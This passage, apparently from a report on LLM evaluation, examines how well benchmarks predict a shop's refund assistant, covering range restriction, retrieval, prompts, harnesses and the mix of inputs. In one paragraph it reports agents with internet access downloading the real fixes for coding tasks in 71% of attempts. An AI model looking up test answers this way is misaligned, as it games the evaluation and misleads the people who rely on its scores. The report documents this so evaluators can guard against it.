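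In Zhu's data, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor (R² = 0.505). When he removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points was just under the 15-point threshold he had set before the analysis. Its 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are also compatible with no drop. With one row per model instead of one per setting, the drop was 24.1 points. Part of the date trend is real progress. A leaderboard that mixes old and new models ranks them largely by age, but the remaining 59.6% suggests that models of the same age also differ in something general.

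Epoch AI also found hints of a second dimension in benchmark scores. This second component has positive weights on tests in which agents operate computers and do office work, and negative weights on video understanding and very hard maths. The five models with the highest values are all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant when Epoch compared it with random data.

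Epoch AI discusses two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability improves performance on everything, so a better model should also be better at tasks that nobody trained it for. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both explanations would produce nearly the same table of benchmark scores, but they have different implications for the shop. If the contingent explanation is right, progress on popular benchmarks need not carry over to a kind of request that developers have ignored. Epoch considers the second component, Claudiness, weak evidence for the contingent explanation.

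Epoch suggests finding an unusual test that models have not trained on and checking whether their scores follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar by adapting three psychological tests for language models. Scores on these tests correlated positively with scores on standard benchmarks, but the tests also revealed separate weaknesses. In one test, the model has to find tokens hidden in boxes without searching the same box needlessly. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as an image, and 0.989 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. A similar weakness could appear when a customer sends a shop's model a photograph of a cracked kettle, and the shop would not learn of it from a high general score.

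### Benchmarks built from paid work

Benchmarks made from actual jobs might capture something about work that general benchmarks miss. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years of experience build tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. Zhu's study used GDPval as one of four economic benchmarks. The others were Terminal-Bench v2.1, in which agents complete tasks through a computer's command line, and two customer-service tests, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. In these, an agent talks with a simulated customer, and the grader checks whether the final state of a database complies with the policy.

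Zhu first asked whether the four economic benchmarks form a factor of their own once the date trend is removed. He compared the strength of each factor with what the same amount of random data would produce, and only one factor was stronger. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor by the rule he had chosen in advance. When he extracted three factors anyway, all four loaded on the same one, but so did several benchmarks that he had not classed as economic.

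He also hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The simplest forecast, based on each model's average on those eleven, accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and one based on three factors accounted for 81%. The three-factor forecast's error was lower by 0.037 squared standard deviations (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). It did a little better even though the economic benchmarks did not form a factor.

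These two results are compatible because a small but consistent gain in prediction is easier to detect than a second factor, which has to be strong to stand out from random numbers in a sample of 96. Using three factors also improved the forecasts for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the gain was not specific to paid work.

The gain depends on the forecasting method, though. The figures above come from ridge regression, which predicts a score as a weighted sum of the inputs and keeps the weights small. A similar linear method gave almost the same gain. Zhu also tried two methods that combine many decision trees, each of which sorts models into groups by cut-off values. With these, three factors predicted worse than the simple average on all four economic benchmarks, and squared error rose by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods also had larger errors than ridge regression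 when they used only the average, so they may have had too little data to use extra inputs well. But Zhu's plan did not specify a method in advance, so the advantage of several factors is tentative, and less certain than the 77% from a simple average.

Even that figure is limited, because the forecast could still use benchmarks closely related to the hidden one. When Zhu hid τ²-Bench, for example, the forecast could use τ³-Banking, a test from the same family. He did not try hiding all four economic benchmarks at once, which would be closer to the shop's situation. When he grouped the twelve benchmarks by how strongly they correlate, ten formed one block, leaving out τ²-Bench and IFBench, a test of following instructions. A refund assistant mostly talks to customers and follows instructions, so the shop has some reason to expect a general index to predict its assistant's performance less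 well than it predicts the average benchmark.

Wan and colleagues tested more directly whether a test tailored to an occupation predicts how well models do its work better than a general benchmark does. For each of 43 GDPval occupations, they had a language model play a worker and write 50 requests, which a stronger model checked. They ran ten models on these requests and had an LLM judge compare each answer with one from o3-mini, the reference model. The resulting rankings correlated with the GDPval rankings for the same occupations at 0.67 on average. In most comparisons with general benchmarks, the tailored tests predicted GDPval at least as well, though only seven of nine results were statistically significant.

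This is modest support for tailored tests, because the comparison covered only ten models and counted ties as successes. The tailored tests also consisted of single chat requests, while GDPval requires finished products such as a legal brief. But Wan and colleagues estimate that their requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's, although they have only low to medium confidence in the second figure. Inexpensive tests that imitate a job can apparently predict as well as a general benchmark or better, even when a language model writes the requests. The study doesn't show how much better real requests from the job would do.

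### Choosing among similar models

All these correlations were calculated across models of very unequal ability. One benchmark in Epoch's data covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. The shop owner is comparing three or four recent models that all do well on benchmarks, and among similar models the same benchmark predicts other scores much less well. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

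It is easy to calculate. Let r be the correlation between a general score and a task score in the whole pool, and measure both scores in standard deviations of the pool. The task score then equals r times the general score, plus a remainder that is unrelated to the general score and has a variance of 1 − r². Now take a shortlist on which the general scores are only u times as spread out as in the pool. The general score contributes a variance of r²u² to the task score there, while the remainder still contributes 1 − r². The squared correlation is the general score's share of the total, so the correlation within the shortlist is:

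r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose r is 0.9, which is higher than most of the correlations above. If the general scores have a standard deviation of 15 points in the pool and 3 points on the shortlist, u is 0.2. The top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The bottom is the square root of 0.19 + 0.0324, or about 0.47. The correlation within the shortlist is therefore about 0.38.

| Correlation in the whole pool | Shortlist half as spread out (u = 0.5) | Shortlist a fifth as spread out (u = 0.2) |
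|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

If both scores follow bell curves and their correlation is r, the chance that the model with the higher general score is also better at the task is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. That chance is about 86% for two random models from the pool (r = 0.9) but about 62% for two from the shortlist (r = 0.38), compared with 50% for a coin toss.

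The general score predicts task scores less well on the shortlist because the shortlisted models are so close in general ability, not because the score has become less accurate. In this example, it accounts for about 15% of the variance in task scores on the shortlist, compared with 81% in the pool. The remaining 85% on the shortlist is a mixture of real differences at the task and measurement error. If it is mostly error, the models are nearly equal at refunds and the owner can take the cheapest. If it is mostly real, picking by general score may lead her to miss a much better assistant. She can't tell which is true without testing the models on refunds.

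The formula assumes that the relationship is linear, that the shortlist is chosen by general score, and that the remainder varies as much among the best models as among the rest. Real leaderboards won't meet these conditions exactly, and the formula is only approximate for rank correlations like Epoch's.

There is little published data on models from the same period. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calculated the average correlation between MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH within separate periods. It was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among seven from the following six months, and 0.43 among four later ones. Krakauer links the decline to the arrival of models that specialise in reasoning, but range restriction or scores near the ceiling on the older tests could produce a similar decline. With only four models, the last figure could easily be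 due to chance, and Krakauer treats the results as provisional. They are consistent with the formula but too few to test it.

### From benchmarks to deployed products

A high correlation between two benchmarks may also not help much to predict performance on tasks that resemble neither. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that maths and coding take up 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of US jobs. Agent benchmarks seem to agree with each other less reliably. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of six varied agent benchmarks that found rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85. At the lower end, results on one benchmark would hardly help in choosing a model for the other. Patel and colleagues therefore propose that leaderboards judge agents partly by how well their ranks hold up on new tasks, a proposal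 also supported by rank changes between public and hidden tests.

None of these correlations involves results from a deployed product. GDPval comes closest, but it is still a benchmark with prepared tasks. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the deployment outcomes people assume they represent. Zhu leaves open whether the scores in his study predict how well models do professional work with tools and real interaction.

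The opposite claim, that benchmarks are almost useless to a buyer, often rests on experience more than data. In *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work*, Yan writes that off-the-shelf evals "barely correlate with application-specific performance", but he gives no correlation to support this. The article also offers a discount on his friends' course about evals. His claim is narrower than it sounds when people repeat it, because it concerns ready-made measures for tasks such as summarising and translating, for example how many words a summary shares with a reference text. He does not compare MMLU scores with product results, so his experience with those measures isn't evidence about general benchmarks.

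A direct study would run ten or more models in the same refund assistant, send each a random share of real requests, count the correct refunds, and compare the resulting ranking with the benchmark ranking. Few businesses have a reason to do this. A shop that has used two models has only two data points, which always give a correlation of 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. Running ten models would mean giving some customers an assistant that the shop expects to be worse.

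Even a perfect correlation would only show how the models rank. The model that scores best on a benchmark and is also best at handling refunds might get 98% of requests right, or 60%. The system's owner needs to know that rate before letting it issue refunds, and the rate depends partly on the rest of the system.

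## How prompts, tools and retrieval change the result

How often an assistant handles refunds correctly depends on the model and on everything the shop adds to it. A published score also depends on what the evaluators added, such as the solved examples in an MMLU prompt or the harness in a coding test. The owner could read that score as a description of her assistant if these additions hardly mattered, but in recent experiments the effect of changing them ranged from nothing to more than 40 percentage points.

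### When the search misses the right passage

Retrieval is the easiest addition to reason about, because its effect follows from three numbers. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return a kettle that she bought in a sale, and one passage of the returns policy has the answer. Let h be the share of such questions for which the search finds the right passage. Let a be the model's accuracy when it has the passage, and b its accuracy when it doesn't. The search succeeds on a share h of the questions, and the model gets a of those right. It fails on the remaining 1 − h, and the model gets b of those right. Adding the two groups gives:

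P(correct) = h·a + (1 − h)·b

A strong model might answer 95% of questions correctly when the search finds the right passage, but only 10% when it doesn't, since even a strong model can seldom guess one shop's rules. If the search finds the passage 70% of the time, the assistant is right in 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 of cases, or 69.5%. A weaker model might score 88% with the passage and 5% without it. Paired with a search that succeeds 90% of the time, it would be right in 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.05 of cases, or 79.7%. The assistant with the weaker model is right about ten points more often, even though that model is less accurate both with and without the passage.

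| | Search succeeds 70% of the time | Search succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model (a = 0.95, b = 0.10) | 69.5% | 86.5% |
| Weaker model (a = 0.88, b = 0.05) | 63.1% | 79.7% |

In this invented example, switching to the stronger model adds six or seven points, and the better search adds about 17. Each extra point of h adds a − b points of accuracy, so better search helps most when the model does well with the document and badly without it. The weaker model scores higher than the stronger one's 69.5% when its search succeeds more than 78% of the time.

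A benchmark of memorised knowledge, such as MMLU, measures something like b for general facts, and a reading test that supplies the text measures something like a. No public benchmark can measure h, because it depends on this shop's documents, its search software and how its customers write.

The formula treats the three numbers as independent, but in practice they affect each other. If the search tends to fail on vague messages that the model would also misread, fixing the search improves results less than the formula predicts. An outdated passage can also do more harm than a missing one, because the model may answer from the outdated policy, whereas with no policy it may reply that it lacks the information. Some questions need two passages, such as the rule for sale items and the exception for faulty goods. If the search finds each of them 90% of the time, independently, it finds both only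 81% of the time.

Real values of a and b can also be much closer together. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested whether assistants at a simulated bank follow its rules of conduct. In one set-up, the assistant could read the bank's manual only through a keyword search that returned two sections at a time. It retrieved a relevant section in 513 of 624 episodes, so h was about 82%. It avoided breaking a rule in 89.7% of those episodes and 82.9% of the others, or 88.5% overall. If the formula's assumptions hold, a perfect search would have added about one point. An assistant can avoid many forbidden actions without having read the rules against them, but it can't guess a refund deadline.

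A shop can raise h by using a more thorough search. Patel and colleagues describe a comparison, on ten industrial-maintenance scenarios, between a single search before answering and an agent that searches in several steps. With Llama-4-Maverick-17B, accuracy was 50% to 68% for the single search and about 90% for the agent. The agent took about two minutes per answer instead of 9 to 20 seconds, and used 4.5 to 10 times as many tokens. A smaller model, Granite-3-8B, reached only 60% with the multi-step search, which is within the larger model's range for a single search.

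Ten scenarios are too few to estimate the size of the gain precisely. The delay is less uncertain, and it may make multi-step search too slow for live chat but still suitable for emailed complaints.

### One prompt change, three results

Prompts are easy to change, so teams change them often and share what worked. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust such advice. The researchers, who work at the software company EPAM, measured how well models classify users' messages by intent, such as a complaint or a question. They rewrote one description in the prompt and compared accuracy before and after on three deployments, each a model as hosted by a particular service. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on the first, fell by 3.4 on the second and did not change on the third. They conclude that the effect of tuning a prompt is specific to the combination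 of prompt and deployment, and that the test result should be stored with the names of both.

Shifts of this size could partly be noise. One pass of the test took 72 model calls, so if each call classified one message, 4.6 points is about three messages. Elsewhere in the paper, Grynets and colleagues report a difference as an effect only if it exceeds the combined spread of repeated runs of both versions. They rejected an apparent gain of 18.7 points under this rule because the repeats varied by 20.3.

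Whether the shifts are real or noise, the shop's owner has to test the change more than once on her own system. If they are real, a prompt that helped another assistant may harm hers. If they are noise, a team that kept the rewrite after one trial showed a gain of 4.6 points would have learned nothing about whether it helps.

Patel and colleagues cite a larger prompt effect in a system that classifies the condition of industrial equipment. Its agreement with a separate set of fixed rules rose from 68% to 91% after its developers constrained the prompt more tightly, and the gain did not come from a better model. This 23-point change is substantial, although agreement with the rules does not mean the classifications are correct.

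Settings can have equally uneven effects. In another study that Patel and colleagues summarise, researchers tested a planning agent in 40 maintenance scenarios and switched on extended reasoning, which makes a model write out its thinking before it answers. The share of answers rated clear rose from 61% to 92%, and the rate of invented content fell from 12% to 5%. But the agent got no better at fetching the right data or taking steps in the right order, and it took about a fifth longer. Whether the setting is worth using depends on which of these failures the system has.

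### General models against clinical products

Two medical studies from 2026 tested whether a system built for one job beats a general model at that job, and they reached opposite results.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that help doctors with clinical decisions, with the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 (Spichak 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). The general models did better on 500 questions from two public benchmarks, with a panel of three AI models grading the answers. Peer reviewers objected that the general models had probably trained on those questions. The researchers then added 100 questions based on ones physicians had asked, and three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer without knowing its source. The general models again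 did better.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had earlier asked for access to its software to build their own medical AI. The researchers stand by the study and their disclosures. UpToDate's makers objected that nobody could reproduce the sample, since the journal supplement contains only some of the 100 questions.

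Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, then found the reverse. In their study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, without knowing which system wrote each answer. The main measure is the share of comparisons a system wins minus the share it loses. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to zero. Many comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, OpenEvidence won 45.0%, lost 14.7% and tied the remaining 40% or so.

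OpenEvidence ran the survey for this second study, following a plan it had agreed with the researchers, who do not work for it. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. The result was similar but weaker among physicians who had no OpenEvidence account. It was also weaker on questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, where the accuracy figure fell to +14.1.

The two studies used different versions of GPT and Claude, different graders and different rating methods. The first study's questions came from a hospital's own ChatGPT service, and the second's came from OpenEvidence. If doctors have learned to send each tool the questions it handles well, each study favored the tool whose users supplied the questions.

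Both studies also compared finished products with general models that had little added to them. Feng and colleagues gave the general models web search but few clinical instructions, and they warn against treating the scores as the models' upper limit. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, yet every system, including GPT-5.5, won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was longer. A prompt asking for fuller answers might have narrowed the gap.

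A hospital therefore can't conclude from either study that specialised products are better or worse than general models. It also can't tell how much of OpenEvidence's lead came from its model, its sources or its instructions. But it can test the exact products it might buy on its own doctors' questions.

### Large gaps between harnesses

The most dramatic figures concern agent harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which only the harness changed. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another, and the gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points. The web-hosting company Vercel reported that an agent's success rate rose from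 80% to 100% after its developers cut its tools from 15 to 2.

Zhang and colleagues argue from such cases that the harness often affects a score more than the model does, at least for long tasks and models of similar ability. Public results alone can't establish this, because the harnesses came from different teams with different budgets. So the researchers also tested three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice.

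| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Switching harnesses changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a harness changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points. A different model leads in each column.

Two design choices make the harness look more important than it may be elsewhere. The researchers picked three models that were close together on a leaderboard, which leaves the models little room to differ, just as on the owner's shortlist. They also built the minimal harness to be weak. It doesn't retry after a tool fails, shorten a conversation that grows too long or check its output, and few companies would ship it. From the improved to the full harness, the gains were 9 points for GLM-5.1, 5 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6.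 With 100 tasks, the smallest of these could easily be chance.

### Running the same harness twice

Because a model's outputs vary, the same model in the same harness will not pass exactly the same tasks twice. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to six points. A gap between two harnesses is informative only if it is larger than the gap between repeated runs of one harness, and most published comparisons don't include repeated runs.

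Liu and Han used reruns as their baseline for comparison. They ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted 445 others.

On the hard set, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, either from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. Each harness scored highest with some models, but none led on average.

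The larger set supports firmer conclusions about the twelve differences in pass rate, three pairs of harnesses for each of four models. For eight of the twelve, the 90% interval lay entirely within five points of zero. The other four all involved OpenCode and one of the two Qwen models, and for these a gap of more than five points could not be ruled out. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2, although Claude Code starts every step with about 20 times as much text.

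Some gaps were clearly real. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than those of the other two harnesses. The likely cause is that when Qwen reached the maximum length for a reply, Claude Code asked it to continue and OpenCode did not. Truncated replies ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of those failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though chance could still explain the gain (p = 0.076).

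With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode looked like the best harness. It solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each run, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. This 14-point lead almost disappeared on the larger set. So OpenCode was the worst harness for one model and the best for another, and its advantage also depended on the tasks.

Liu and Han also show how a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap in that run alone. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

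Costs differed more than pass rates, though again only for some models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in pass rate. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a similar pattern with two models and 50 tasks. Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. Token counts can exaggerate differences in cost, because an agent resends most of its earlier conversation at every step and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. One vendor in Liu and Han's study charges about 3% of the normal price for such text.

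### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies compare. Liu and Han used three finished products, all of which give the model what it needs to repair code. The largest gaps tend to appear when one harness lacks something important, which is sometimes only a proper connection to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so the low score was due to the adapter rather than the harness or the model.

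How much the harness matters relative to the model also depends on how much the models differ. Zhang and colleagues compared three models of similar ability, so the choice of model could explain little of the variation in scores. In *Agents' Last Exam*, a broader benchmark that Liu and Han cite, scores spanned 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness and 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model. An owner choosing between a very weak and a very strong model should consider the model before the harness.

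The effect of a harness depends on the model, so an average over models can hide large effects in both directions. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 98 scientific research tasks, scored out of 100. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14.1 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15.5 points lower. Averaged over the four models, the difference between the two harnesses was almost exactly zero.

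A harness designed for a specialised field can raise a model's score more than switching from one general-purpose harness to another. *SpatialBench* (2025), by Workman, Yang and colleagues, has 146 problems in spatial biology, the study of where genes are active in a tissue. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 38.4% of them in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in Latch, a harness for biological data. The company behind the benchmark also makes Latch, so it had a reason and an opportunity to tailor the harness to these problems.

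The paper describes a mistake that a specialised harness could plausibly fix. In some of these experiments, a sensible filter keeps cells with as few as 5 to 20 active genes, but most models applied the thresholds of 100 or 200 that are usual for another kind of data. A line in the prompt could correct that. On the quality-control problems, where such filters matter, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21.7% in the basic harness and 55.8% in Latch.

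### Documents, permissions and rules

Liu and Han's results don't justify the shop's picking just any well-made harness, because handling refunds differs from repairing code. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent starts with the bug report and the code. The shop's agent has to find out which of three policy documents is in force and whether this customer may see that order.

In a side experiment, Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one run and the command line in another. Each time, the number of the 45 hard tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. Coding tools overlap, so an agent without an editor can still change a file from the command line. By contrast, a refund assistant has no other way to pay the customer if its refund tool doesn't work.

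Tools can also spoil a test by giving the model access to the answers. In early runs with internet access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from the project's public page in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded these runs and cut off the network. A shop whose assistant can search old tickets has to watch for the same problem, since the assistant could look up the answers to a test built from those tickets.

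Huyut's banking study comes closer to the shop's situation. The simulated bank has a 40-section manual with rules based mostly on EU law, and 13 tools that change a customer's account or record. A case counts as correct if the assistant does nothing forbidden and everything required. Huyut ran four models of moderate size through 156 cases in each of five harnesses:

- a fixed workflow that looks everything up in advance and asks the model for one decision
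- a loop in which the model calls tools step by step, with the full manual in its prompt
- the same loop with the manual available only through search
- the same loop with a long, harmless customer history added to the prompt
- the same loop with a second copy of the model that approves or blocks each action and message

The average share of correct cases across the four models ranged only from 87.3% with search to 92.1% with the reviewer. For qwen3.8-flash-next, the share ranged from 82.1% to 93.6%, which moved it from last place to first. The harness made no detectable difference for deepseek-v4.1-flash.

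This looks like the interaction in the coding studies, but the evidence is weaker. If the harness affected all four models equally, differences this uneven would turn up about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), above the usual 5% threshold. Huyut calls the result suggestive. The bank and its customers are invented, and the models ran with reasoning switched off, so stronger models might respond differently.

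The reviewer's effect is better established. It reduced the share of cases with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the assistant refuse more valid requests, though it used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. But the reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the model. Many failures involved counting days, such as deciding whether a customer was still within the 14-day period for withdrawing from a loan. In every harness, the assistant handled between 67% and 71% of the withdrawal cases correctly, and adding the reviewer made no difference. Huyut suggests using ordinary code for such rules, and the same applies to the shop's count of days since delivery.

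A pilot of the study also helps explain why some comparisons find no harness effect. The pilot's manual had only eleven sections, customers stated how many days had passed, and at least 97.3% of cases were correct in every harness. The differences appeared after Huyut lengthened the manual, replaced the day counts with dates and had customers argue back. If the shop tests its assistant on simple requests, every set-up may look equally good.

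### The best configuration or the one in use

How much effort an evaluator should put into the harness depends on what the test is for. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help someone break into computer networks. An attacker can choose the prompt, tools and harness, and keep whatever works. A success in any harness shows the model has the ability, but a failure in a poor harness is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Tests for dangerous abilities therefore need the best configuration evaluators can find.

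Even then, the score is only a lower limit, because someone may later find a better configuration. With only the basic harness on SpatialBench, an evaluator would have scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 38.4%, more than 23 points below what it could already do. Evaluators can also overestimate a system, though this risk is smaller. If they try ten harnesses on the same tasks and report the highest score, the winner's curse inflates it, as it does at the top of a leaderboard. They can avoid this by running the winning harness again on new tasks.

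The shop's owner, by contrast, needs to test the assistant her customers will use, including its cheap model, its step limit and its imperfect search. Suppose she tests the stronger model on a clean copy of the returns policy, where the search succeeds 90% of the time, but the live collection still contains old versions and the search succeeds 70% of the time. The formula gives 86.5% for her test but 69.5% for the live assistant. Testing a better configuration still shows her how much an improvement would help, but it doesn't measure what customers get today.

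The configuration also changes over time. Liu and Han cite a study that found popular coding harnesses release more than two new versions a day. It also found that 35 successive versions of one harness brought no significant gain in score, while token use nearly doubled. A team that builds on such a harness needs to know which version it tested and to repeat at least a small test after an update.

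Evaluators comparing models have to treat the harness as part of the experiment. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two designs: the same harness for every model, or a grid in which every model runs in several harnesses. For the shop, the obvious choice is to run each candidate model in the shop's own harness. But if staff have spent months adjusting the prompt to the current model, a new model starts at a disadvantage, and a fair comparison requires some tuning for it too.

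The EU's AI Act separates the two kinds of test in a similar way. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate the model itself, including by trying to make it misbehave. Providers of high-risk systems must test whether the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, using measures and thresholds set beforehand. In banking, high-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, and Huyut notes that the obligations for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, after an amendment in 2026. A bank's customer-service agent is not in the high-risk category, even if it can move money, and remains subject to banking's ordinary rules. A shop's refund assistant would presumably fall outside the category too, so the high-risk rules would not require the owner to test it before customers use it.

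## How the mix of inputs can reverse a ranking

Even if the shop's owner tests the same assistant her customers use, its score depends on which requests she includes. An assistant that is good at routine returns and bad at policy exceptions will score well if most of the test requests are routine returns. When two assistants have different strengths, the mix of requests can determine which one scores higher.

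### A score is a weighted sum

Sort the requests into n kinds. Let f be the share of requests that are of a given kind, and s the system's success rate on that kind. Then:

expected score = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ

A system has its own success rate on each kind of input, while the share of each kind depends on the test or the job. Benchmark builders set the shares when they choose how many questions of each kind to include, whether or not they have a particular job in mind.

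Take two invented refund assistants. System A is better at simple requests, and system B is better at exceptions to the returns policy.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on simple requests | 98% | 92% |
| Success on policy exceptions | 60% | 80% |
| Score if 80% of requests are simple | 90.4% | 89.6% |
| Score if 40% of requests are simple | 75.2% | 84.8% |

A's score in the third row is 0.80 × 98 + 0.20 × 60 = 90.4. The winner changes between the third and fourth rows even though neither system does. A scores 6 points higher than B on simple requests and 20 points lower on exceptions, so the two tie when the share p of simple requests satisfies 6p = 20(1 − p), which gives p = 20/26, or about 77%.

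A shop where 80% of requests are simple in October could easily drop below 77% after a January sale, when more customers ask about sale items. Choosing B when 80% of requests are simple lowers the score by 0.8 points, while choosing A when only 40% are simple lowers it by 9.6. An owner who is unsure of her mix might therefore prefer B, even if A did better on last month's requests. If her software could reliably tell the two kinds of request apart, she could send each to the better system and score 94.4% on the October mix.

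Success rates can differ between kinds of input by much more than this. Patel and colleagues describe an industrial maintenance agent that passed 84.1% of scenarios about bearings and 42.7% of scenarios in the same format about motors. That agent would succeed about 80% of the time in a plant where 90% of the work concerns bearings and the rest motors, but about 47% of the time if those shares were reversed.

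### How large a lead has to be

Changing the mix of requests can't reverse the ranking of two systems if one is better at every kind of request, and is unlikely to if one is far ahead. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) recalculated MMLU scores with three sets of weights: one by number of questions, one equal for all subjects, and one that doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The leading model's score ranged from 77.6% to 79.7%, but the ranking stayed the same. That model led the runner-up by about ten points each time, and doubling some weights is a fairly mild change.

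Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, calculate how large a model's lead on a benchmark has to be to ensure that it also leads on the job. They place all questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. Let W be the average distance questions would have to move along the scale to turn the benchmark's mix into the job's mix. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gap between two models changes with difficulty. The gap on the benchmark and the gap on the job then differ by at most L × W, so a model that leads on the benchmark by more than L × W also leads on the job.

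In the refund example, simple requests sit at 0 on the scale and exceptions at 1. A leads B by 6 points on simple requests and trails by 20 on exceptions, so L is 26 points if the gap changes steadily between them. Cutting the share of simple requests from 80% to 40% moves 40% of all requests from 0 to 1, so W is 0.4. The product is 10.4 points, which is the difference between A's lead of 0.8 points in the first mix and its deficit of 9.6 in the second. A would have needed a lead of more than 10.4 points to be sure of staying ahead after this change.

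The theorem is hard to use in practice, because L depends on how both models do at every level of difficulty, and the owner rarely knows her job's mix. When the job's mix is unknown, Sun, Yu and colleagues compare each benchmark's mix with an even spread of difficulty. W was at least 0.10 for 10 of their 25 benchmarks, and 0.148 for HumanEval. If the gap between two models changed steadily by 20 points from the easiest problems to the hardest, switching from HumanEval's mix to an even one would move the gap by at most 3 points. A change of that size could reverse the ranking of two models with close scores, but not of two models 10 points apart.

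### Kinds of request that the test lacks

If a benchmark's mix of questions differs from the deployment's, the owner can correct for it when the publisher reports a success rate for each kind of question. She multiplies each rate by that kind's share of her own inputs and adds the results. She can't do this for a kind that the benchmark lacks, because it has no success rate. The usual correction weights each test item by its kind's share of the deployment's inputs divided by that kind's share of the test. For a missing kind, this would mean dividing by zero, so *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) assumes that every kind of input in the deployment also occurs in the test data.

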